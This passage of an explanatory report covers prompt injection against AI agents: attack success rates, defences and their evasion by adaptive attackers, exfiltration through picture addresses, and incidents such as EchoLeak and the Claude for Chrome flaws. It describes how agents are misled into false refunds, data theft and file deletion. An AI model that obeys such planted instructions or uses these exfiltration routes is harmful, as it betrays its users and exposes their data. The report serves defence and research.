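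About 3.2% of all attempts (8,648) succeeded. The rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked was much higher, at 13 of 37 for Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants could read the whole conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. But requiring attackers to conceal the action lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time and met the conditions on its answer in about half of those cases. Unconcealed attacks can still do harm, since a shop that pays a false refund loses the money even if the assistant mentions it.

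This time, more capable models were not easier targets. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against models that scored better on a hard science exam, but the correlation was weak and could have been chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the exam, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think each developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

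They also tested whether attacks that worked on one model worked on others. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Some of the strategies that transferred best imitated the formatting that separates messages, or the messages themselves, as one would expect if models learn the boundaries between messages as a convention.

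All of these models are at least a year old. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Gray Swan has repeated the competition in 2026, most recently in August, and mentions a larger public contest against agents set up the way companies deploy them.

### Why the number of attempts matters

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

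1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Further attempts are easy to make, since a dishonest customer can send more e-mails and thousands of agents may read a single web page.

But real attempts are not independent. Suppose one product in a hundred always obeys a certain injection and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks a product at random and tries a hundred times still has only a 1% chance. The competition results lie between this case and full independence. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario. Independent attempts at 0.5% each would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but participants broke only 35%. Part of the gap may come from participants concentrating on some scenarios. Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts if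 they learn from failures. Against several models, successes came faster for a while, possibly because participants had found a method that worked and reused it.

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The table gives figures from Anthropic's cards, as reported by VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6 and by The Decoder for the two later models.

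| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
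| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

The model that withstood every attack in the coding test failed most of the time in the screen test when the attacker had 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have had a 79% chance of succeeding within eight attempts, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others.

Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that no attack succeeded in a test of browser agents across 129 scenarios. This is a large improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The Decoder notes that Anthropic claims near immunity for its own software. A company that builds a separate product on the same model may not have the same safeguards.

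Attack success rates can also measure different things. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported the share of attacks that worked. Digital Applied (2026) cites a rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, in coding tests with 200 attempts per scenario. That could be the share of scenarios in which an attack worked, which would be fewer than one in 200, or the share of attempts that worked, which would give an attacker a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts.

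Models from other developers have improved too. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 2.5% on Opus 4.5. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, which covers another benchmark, lists attack success rates from May 2026 of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those rates describe models that have since been replaced, and readers can't compare them with the figures in the table without knowing how many attempts the attackers had and which safeguards were on.

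### What observers have seen outside laboratories

People are already planting instructions for AI products on the public web. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page per 100,000 addresses. Most came from a small number of templates, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Many were meant to disrupt or detect AI visitors, protect the site's content or improve somebody's reputation, and some targeted hiring systems and customer-support agents. In the team's experiments, models obeyed such text in at most 8% of cases, a rate that occurred with smaller models reading plain text.

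Google searched for prompt injections in a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Its researchers looked for typical phrases, then had a model classify the results and people check them. Most of the early hits were harmless articles about prompt injection. The real injections were mainly pranks, requests about how to summarise a page, promotion of a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data, and several tried to get an agent to delete the files on its user's machine. Google judged these crude and unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying count, so the increase may amount to only a few pages.

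Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, has a more alarmed tone. Unit 42 is the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks. Besides 12 numbered cases, the report describes a page selling "military glasses", where hidden text was meant to make an AI reviewer approve a scam advertisement. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attempt of its kind, and knows of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in use. The report classifies attacks by what the attackers intended, because Unit 42 could see little of which attacks had worked. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make a model produce irrelevant output, while 14.2% aimed to destroy data.

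Fraudsters have also started to target AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One disguised a payment scam as software documentation and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. Direct attacks on agents have had other aims. In January 2026, Check Point told Salivio (*Attackers target AI agents with prompt & tool hacks*, 2026) that early attackers mostly tried to extract internal instructions, get around safety controls and exploit the tools connected to a model.

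All of this is much better evidence of attempts than of harm. A web scan finds planted text but not the agents that read it, and it misses e-mail, private code repositories and company documents. Google's scan also left out most social media. Usually only the agent's owner can tell whether an injection worked, and only if the owner kept a record of what the agent read and did.

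## Training and filters against prompt injection

The shop's developers can try at several points to stop a hostile e-mail from misleading the assistant. They can choose a model trained to give outside text less authority, label the e-mail as untrusted, or have another model screen or edit it first. They can also check whether the assistant's next action still depends on what the user asked for. All of these defences rely on a model responding to text as intended. Restrictions outside the model instead limit what a misled assistant can do.

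### Training a model to rank instructions

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source. The system message from the model's provider comes first, then the application developer's message, then the user's, and text returned by tools comes last. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking as a rule about sets of replies. Let B₀ be all the replies the model could give, and Cᵢ the replies that the i-th source allows, counting from the top. Then

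Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have a reply in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

If the shop forbids refunds above 100 euros and an e-mail contains a request for an answer in French, the model can follow both instructions, so it answers in French. If the e-mail contains a demand for a 900-euro refund, the model can't follow both, so it ignores the demand. Read literally, the rule would also make the model follow any instruction in the e-mail that nobody higher up had forbidden.

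The training data are simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, with a blank for a lower-ranking message. An attacking model writes that message, tries it on the model in training and revises it if the attack fails. A short program checks whether the reply followed the higher-ranking instruction, and reinforcement learning makes replies that pass more likely. Some tasks contain a harmless request that looks forbidden, and the model fails them if it refuses. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95% to 83%.

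After the training, GPT-5 Mini followed the ranking 94% of the time on average across 16 tests, up from 84%. It resisted every attack in OpenAI's own fixed set of prompt injections, up from 44%. On a public test, it improved only from 88% to 91%. The training also slightly reduced how often the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, from 71% of comparisons to 66%.

Ranking messages by source fails when the source does not determine what the agent should do. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models learn fewer than five fixed ranks and may not handle more. A company's agent may read e-mails from a manager and a supplier, which all arrive as tool text with the same low rank. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), the same tool message can be data or an instruction, depending on the context. A colleague's list of corrections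 is data if the user wants a summary, but instructions if the user wants the agent to make the corrections.

### Marking outside text

Some defenses change the prompt instead of training the model. Spotlighting puts markers around text from tools and includes an explanation of them in the prompt. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. With both methods, the model still receives the whole text, including any injection.

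*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of label on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, the test with simulated accounts. Averaged over four fixed attack wordings, the attacker reached the goal in 16.1% of test cases without a defence, 13.4% with markers and 9.2% with the repeated request. Neither label reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking. Labels are therefore a precaution with little downside, but like the special tokens around messages, they don't enforce anything.

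### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is usually a small language model trained on harmless text and known injections. It scores each document, and the product blocks those that score above a threshold.

Suppose a company's agents read a million documents, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. The detector catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore catches 99 of the 100 malicious documents, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. That makes about 10,100 alarms, of which 99 are real. If r is the share of documents that are malicious, c the share of those that the detector catches and w the share of harmless documents that it flags, then

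share of alarms that are real = rc / (rc + (1 − r)w)

which is about 1% here. At a minute per alarm, checking them all would take one person about four weeks of full-time work. A better catch rate would hardly help, since catching all 100 would add only one real alarm. To make half of the alarms real, the developers would have to cut wrong flags from 1% of harmless documents to about 0.01%.

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. In the web scan by Khodayari and colleagues, roughly one address in 100,000 led to a page with an injection. At that rate, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. An inbox that attackers target could receive injections at a much higher rate.

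Detectors can also do much worse than 1%. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, one small detector raised an alarm on 62% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. GPT-4o, used as a detector, raised no false alarms but missed at least 21% of the injections. These rates are per task, and a task can involve several documents, so the rate per document would be lower.

If a product blocks flagged documents without asking anyone, false alarms can prevent it from completing legitimate tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two detectors, PIGuard and one from Protect AI, reduced the share of completed ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model tested.

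### Removing text and comparing actions

A second model can delete the suspicious part of a document and pass on the rest, so a false alarm removes a sentence or two rather than the whole document. DataFilter, PromptArmor and one component of a larger defence called DRIFT work this way. In the tests reported in *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), agents with the DRIFT component still completed 98% of ordinary tasks.

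The result depends on how well the editing model recognises the injection. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested PromptArmor with two small open models. It reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 18.9% to 8.5% with one, but only from 36.4% to 31.4% with the other.

Zhu and colleagues' defence, MELON, checks the agent's actions instead of the text. Suppose a shop employee asks the assistant to list today's complaints, and one e-mail contains an order to issue a refund. After reading the e-mails, the assistant proposes a refund. Before the refund is issued, MELON runs the model again on the same e-mails, but replaces the employee's request with a neutral one, such as asking for a summary. If the model proposes the refund again, the e-mails must have prompted it, and MELON stops the agent.

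The program compares the two runs by turning a description of each tool request into a list of numbers, and it raises an alarm if two lists are similar enough. It also keeps requests from earlier neutral runs, because a misled agent may finish the user's task before starting the attacker's.

MELON reduced the average attack success rate on GPT-4o from 16.1% to 0.24%. It also roughly doubled the number of model calls and lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 80% to 68%. MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider these alarms justified because nobody had verified the instructions, but MELON still blocked work that the users had requested.

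Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that got past MELON. In 73% of them, the attacker's goal did not require a tool call, so MELON had no action to compare. One such goal was to make the agent recommend an expensive purchase in its answer.

The paper's title calls the defence provable. The proof covers a version that uses n different neutral requests and averages the n similarity scores. If μ is the expected score for an attack and θ the alarm threshold, the chance of missing the attack is at most

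e^(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With n = 100, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the bound is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. It holds only if the n comparisons err independently and μ stays above θ. An attacker can change μ by rewording the injection, so the bound gives no guarantee against attackers who adapt.

### What happens when attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four kinds of attacker: a gradient method like those used on images, a model that learned to write attacks by reinforcement learning, an automated search that kept revising its best candidates, and more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, they chose the attacker that seemed most likely to succeed.

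For most of the 12 defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. After the attackers adapted, the rate exceeded 90% for most of them. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants together succeeded in all.

This was a worst-case test. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and when searching for ways past a detector they had access to its confidence score, which real attackers seldom do. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail and did not study what resources an attack would require.

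The AutoDojo benchmark uses a much weaker attacker, which learns only whether an injection worked. A language model revises the injection six times using that result. Ma and colleagues used the benchmark to test ten defences on five models. The table shows the share of test cases in which fixed and adapted attacks succeeded in AgentDojo's environments. Nasr and colleagues ran the adapted attacks on MELON, and the higher figure is for attackers who knew exactly how MELON worked.

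| Defence | Method | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Labels | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MELON | Comparing actions | 1.3% | 76% to 95% | Zhu and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0.0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Removing text | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |

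PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through more than a quarter of the adapted ones. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence, so PIGuard roughly halved its success rate. The stronger attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* could see PIGuard's scores and succeeded against it in 71% of cases.

A defence can also get credit for the model's own resistance. Without any defence, the fixed attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases, so even a useless filter would have scored almost perfectly on that model.

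Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded in 17% of cases when the user had specified the whole task, and in 54% when the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions an outside text contained. In the vaguer tasks, an injection can pass as ordinary content because the agent is already looking for instructions in that text.

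### False statements instead of orders

An attacker can make an agent carry out its assigned task incorrectly without giving it a new one. In one of the 90 cases in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues at Amazon, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer wants $1,074.99. In the evidence, the buyer might order the agent to pay the larger sum, cite a false refund policy, claim that the displayed price leaves out a repair allowance, or state that the authorised total is $1,074.99. If the attack works, the agent issues a refund, as it was supposed to, but for the wrong amount.

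Zhang and colleagues call this task tampering. They count a text as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority over, whether or not it sounds like an order. By this definition, a customer who lies about a shop's refund policy is attempting an injection, while one who falsely reports a cracked grinder is spreading misinformation, because the customer is the proper source for that complaint.

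The study tested seven defences on five models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs, and marking the outside text reduced this only to 15.6%. DRIFT's text-removing component cut it to 6.6%, but mainly by catching orders, which succeeded in 2.4% of runs, compared with 9.5% for false readings of a displayed value and 12.1% for false claims about the current state of affairs. The benchmark may be easier than real work because every request named the record or procedure that should settle the question, which real users often don't do.

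### Training against attacks that keep changing

Meta SecAlign failed partly because it was trained on a fixed set of attacks. Yang and colleagues reworded 48 of AgentDojo's attacks to make the harmful step look like part of the task, without changing the attacker's goal. Meta SecAlign's failure rate rose from 6% to 21%, and the failure rate of TSGuard, a detector, rose from 8% to 54%.

Their own defence, CODEL, resembles the adversarial training of image classifiers. In each round, a program searches for injections that still mislead the agent, favouring those that take effect only several steps later. Reinforcement learning then rewards the agent for refusing the injected goal and, separately, for making progress on the user's task, so an agent that gives up scores badly.

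With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, CODEL reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 36.4% to 4.2%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 63% to 78%. When Yang and colleagues replaced the search with a fixed set of attacks, the final attack success rate was 9.7%. The trained agent also resisted adaptive attacks not used in its training better than Meta SecAlign did. On AutoDojo, 8.1% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 18.9% for Meta SecAlign, and on a similar test called ASPI, 12.4% succeeded, compared with 17.5%.

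These results are good, but they come from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those in leading products. Yang and colleagues also did not test CODEL against human attackers, who were the most successful in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

### Could any such defence be complete?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that whether a message is an attack depends on its context rather than its wording. Suppose an e-mail requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if the head did approve it, but otherwise the same e-mail is an attack.

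The proof compares two situations, one where acting is right and one where it is wrong, that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can. The agent must therefore act with the same probability p in both. It carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so the agent can reduce one only by increasing the other.

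In one experiment, two detectors from Meta had to distinguish e-mails that falsely claimed the user's permission from similar e-mails that did not. They did about as well as guessing. The test was hard because the detectors saw only the e-mail and not what the user had authorised, but detectors in real products often have the same limitation.

In another experiment, an attacking model could revise its e-mails up to 15 times in each of three separate runs. It got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, mostly by inventing evidence of permission. The original e-mails had succeeded in 0.67%.

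Whether a product will face such a pair of situations depends on what its agent can check, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge, and the proof doesn't show that every product will. The shop's assistant can look up the price paid for a grinder and ask staff about a supposed approval. Clearer instructions help too. In a test where one e-mail mixed authorised and unauthorised requests, GPT-5.4 sent an unauthorised message in 34% of scenarios, but in none once the user had said that messages to outsiders needed approval. The argument is strongest for agents that work alone on claims nobody can verify.

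Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a theorem about defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Let f(x) measure how harmful the model's response to prompt x would be, and call x safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ (tau). A defence D turns each prompt x into D(x). It could have three desirable properties:

- *Continuity*: similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
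- *Utility preservation*: D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- *Completeness*: f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

By the theorem, no defence can have all three properties if f is continuous, some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning in one piece. Suppose a path of safe prompts leads to the border of the safe region. D leaves every prompt on the path unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves the border prompt unchanged. That prompt scores exactly τ, so D's output does not score below τ as required.

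The proof is correct, and a computer has checked it, but the basic result may limit a defender very little. Suppose prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. A defence that leaves numbers up to 0.5 unchanged and replaces any larger x with 1 − x is continuous, and it fails only at 0.5 itself. Bhatt and colleagues prove that a whole region stays unsafe only under the further condition that harm rises steeply at the border compared with how fast the defence can reduce it.

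The theorem's assumptions also fit real filters poorly. Text consists of separate tokens, and adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A detector that either blocks or passes a document is not continuous. Bhatt and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover such detectors, training, output checks or human review. They also prove that, for finite sets of prompts, a complete defence that leaves safe prompts alone must turn two different prompts into the same one, which is what a filter that deletes injections is supposed to do.

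### What a partial defence is worth

Even a defence that sometimes fails can make attacks take more attempts. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini, with bounties for success, and let them revise their attempts. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against a version trained to rank instructions. When a second copy of the trained model also checked each reply, they succeeded in 7.1%. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4% and then to 0.2%. The model only had to follow simple rules, such as keeping a secret, so the figures may not carry over to agents with tools.

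Nasr and colleagues also call detectors limited but useful, because they stop unsophisticated attacks. Most of the malicious injections that Google found on the public web were unsophisticated.

Adding more defences helps less than multiplying their failure rates would imply, because an attacker can search for wording that passes all of them at once. If two filters each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both. Nasr and colleagues still got through when they combined several detectors.

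The extra effort also matters less if one successful attack works in many places. The e-mails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker wrote for Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 93%. An attacker who can download the shop's filter can also practise on a private copy, where failed attempts take almost no effort and don't alert the shop.

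## How a misled model causes damage: excessive access and open exits

A language model can only produce text. Suppose a hostile e-mail misleads the shop's support assistant about the refund policy. If the assistant has no tools, it gives a wrong answer, which does harm only if somebody believes it. If it can send requests to the payment provider, the same mistake costs the shop money.

The size of the loss depends mostly on what the assistant has access to. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 hostile e-mails a year and the assistant obeys 1% of them. If the refund tool pays at most 100 euros per e-mail, the ten successful attacks cost the shop no more than 1,000 euros. But if the assistant can also search the records of all 40,000 customers and e-mail the results to anyone, a single successful attack can expose every customer. A model that obeyed only 0.1% of the e-mails would still fail about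 once a year.

### A program that uses its rights for someone else

Security engineers knew this kind of failure as the confused deputy long before language models. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A company that rented out computer time had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

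The operating system checked the compiler's rights correctly but could not detect that a customer had chosen the file. Similarly, when the shop's payment provider receives a refund request from the assistant, it can check the assistant's rights but cannot detect whose instructions the assistant is following.

Many companies try to limit the risk by letting an assistant read only what the employee using it may read. This stops employees from using the assistant to spy on each other. It does much less against an outsider, because the permission check passes for any file the employee may open, even if the employee didn't want it opened.

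### Three conditions for stealing data

In June 2025 Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, described three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He called the combination the "lethal trifecta". The attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by collecting private data and sending it where the attacker can read it. Engineers call this last step exfiltration. If any one of the three conditions is missing, this kind of theft fails.

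The support assistant meets all three conditions. Its mailbox and order records contain names, addresses and purchases, and any stranger can write to the assistant. It can also send data out in its ordinary replies, so a stranger who gets it to look up another customer's address receives that address in the reply.

The shop's assistant has to read complaints, which are untrusted content, and it isn't much use if it can't reply. But the shop could limit the assistant's access to private data to the orders of whoever is writing. For an assistant that summarises internal reports, blocking external communication might be easier, since it doesn't need to contact anyone outside the company.

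The three conditions have to occur in the same task. An agent that reads web pages in one conversation and payroll files in another may be safe if nothing carries over between them, but many agents now have a memory that can carry planted text from one conversation to the next.

Willison's conditions are about data theft, and a product that lacks one of them can still do damage. An attacker doesn't need to learn anything private to get a false refund, and doesn't need anything sent out to make an agent delete its user's files.

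### How a picture can carry data out

Pictures in a model's reply are an exit that is easy to overlook. Chat products usually display the model's output as formatted text, which can include pictures. To show a picture, the browser requests it from whatever web address the model wrote. That address can include extra text, which the server's owner can read in the server's log. So if an injection gets the model to write a picture address that points to the attacker's server and contains a customer's phone number, the browser sends the number there as soon as it displays the reply. The picture can be too small to see, and the user doesn't have to click on anything.

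Links work the same way but normally need a click. Some chat programs automatically fetch a preview of every link, so no click is needed. The model doesn't need an e-mail or web tool for any of this, so a developer who reviewed only the agent's tools could wrongly conclude that it had no way to send data out.

The software that displays the reply can close these exits. It can load pictures only from a short list of approved sites and show links to other sites as plain text. Ordinary code enforces these rules, so an attacker can't get past them just by wording an injection more persuasively, but the rules can still have gaps.

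### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers office workers' questions using their company's e-mail and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. It became public that June as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

The attacker only had to send an employee an ordinary e-mail from outside the company. Its instructions were worded as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and Microsoft's injection detector did not block them. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question on a related subject. Copilot then retrieved the e-mail along with other material, much as the shop's assistant retrieves passages from its help library, and the instructions entered the model's context.

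Copilot could search whatever the employee had access to, including e-mail, stored files and workplace chats. An attacker could take only what Copilot had brought into the conversation, but could instruct the model to pick out the most sensitive part.

The data could leave when the browser loaded a picture. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites from its answers, but the researchers found a link format that the filter missed. Copilot's web page also restricted pictures to approved sites, but these included a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. That service was another confused deputy, because the browser was allowed to contact it and it passed the data on to a server that the browser would have blocked.

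Aim Security described the attack as "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open an attachment or follow a link. The attack still required the employee to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the attacker's e-mail.

Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Its public advisory did not explain what it had changed. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, a statement based on its own records, which outsiders can't check. The researchers showed that the attack worked, but they did not show that anyone had used it to steal data.

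Two of the safeguards that failed, the link filter and the list of approved sites, were conventional software, so Microsoft could permanently fix those particular gaps once it knew about them. The injection detector can't be permanently fixed in this way.

### Output that other software trusts

A browser that loads a picture from an address the model wrote uses the model's output without checking it. Other programs can do the same in ways that let an attacker run code. Suppose the shop's staff review the assistant's draft replies on an internal web page. If a draft contains a script and the page inserts it unchanged, the browser runs the script with the logged-in employee's access. The script could then open other customers' orders without further output from the model.

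LangChain, a widely used framework for building AI products, had a flaw of this kind in 2023 (CVE-2023-29374). One of its components answered arithmetic questions by having a model write a short program, which the component then ran. An attacker who could influence the question could get the model to write a different program, which the component would also run. LangChain's developers replaced the part that ran arbitrary programs with a calculator that evaluates only mathematical expressions.

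Unchecked output and prompt injection are separate weaknesses that attackers often combine. Unchecked output is much easier to fix because the program that receives it is conventional software, so its developers can decide exactly what it will accept. A web page can convert the characters that mark the start of a script so that the browser displays them instead of running the script. A database can receive the output through a parameterised query, the standard protection against SQL injection.

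These repairs stop text from being run as code, but they don't check whether the text is right. A request to refund 900 euros to the wrong person is correctly formatted and contains no script, so only a rule about refunds would catch it.

### Browser and coding agents in July 2026

An agent in a web browser starts with a lot of access because its user is already logged in to many sites. Claude for Chrome, an extension from Anthropic, can click, type and move between pages for its user. Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension* covers an analysis by the security company Zenity, whose researchers noted that the extension stayed logged in at all times and that users could not turn this off. It could therefore act as the user in services such as Google Drive and Slack. Websites have mostly treated clicks in a logged-in browser as coming from a person, and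 they treated Claude's clicks the same way.

In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome that let other extensions make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check whether a click was real, so another extension could fake one (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

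Constantin writes that any extension could do this, but The Hacker News (2026) specifies that the rogue extension must already be able to run a script on claude.ai, Anthropic's website for Claude. Many extensions could still meet that condition, but an attacker first has to get one installed. By default, Claude for Chrome also asked for approval before carrying out the forged task. Users who had turned on "Act without asking" mode got no such request, and for them Manifold raised its rating of the flaw from high to critical.

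This was a confused deputy attack without a prompt injection. The forged click started a task that Anthropic had written itself, so training Claude to distrust instructions in outside text would not have helped. The ordinary code around the model was at fault because it did not check who was making the request.

The browser-security company LayerX had described a broader version of the problem in May. Claude's extension accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, including scripts injected by other extensions. LayerX demonstrated that an extension with no permissions of its own could give Claude arbitrary instructions, bypass its confirmation requests and act in the user's Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub accounts. Anthropic responded by limiting outside callers to a fixed set of tasks, but according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your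 Gmail* (2026), it did not restrict who could request them. Manifold reported the remaining gap to Anthropic in May and found it still open eight releases later, in the version current in July.

The fixed set of tasks reduced the danger, since an attacker who can start nine known tasks has far fewer options than one who can ask for anything. But some of those tasks read private data, and extensions can usually contact outside servers, so the rogue extension could send out any private data it managed to read. IANS's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) also warns that browser agents in general work inside sessions that websites already trust and often connect to several systems at once.

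Coding agents can have a similar problem, because they work with a programmer's access. Also in July, Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service where programmers store code and track work, could steer coding agents to sensitive data. Unlike the forged click, this was an indirect prompt injection. The agent used the developer's permissions to reach the data.

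Suppose an outside contractor can comment on one project, and an employee's agent can read twenty. The contractor hides an instruction in a comment, and the employee asks the agent to deal with the open comments. If the agent reads a password in one of the other projects and repeats it in its reply to the contractor, the instruction has arrived and the password has left through the same comment page. A list of approved sites would not have stopped this, because no data went to a suspicious website.

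The findings about Claude for Chrome and Azure DevOps came from researchers looking for flaws. They show that criminals could have misused the access, but not that any did.

### The Binance theft of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. They had spent months getting into its employees' computers, and one of Binance's internal AI tools was part of their route.

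The first infection was in June. An engineer on the team that looks after Binance's cryptocurrency wallets searched online for a popular AI coding tool to install, according to the company's report as quoted in Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). The engineer ended up with a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what the engineer did and who else worked on the wallets.

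In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a job site. The supposed employer held two interviews, then had the engineer download a test assignment onto a work computer (Muncaster, 2026, *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*). The assignment contained malware that the computer's security tools did not detect.

On October 20, the attackers used this second engineer's computer to get into an internal AI tool, then used the tool to compromise the computers of two wallet engineers. One of them was the engineer from June, now using a replacement machine. On that machine, the attackers found a token that let its holder deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.

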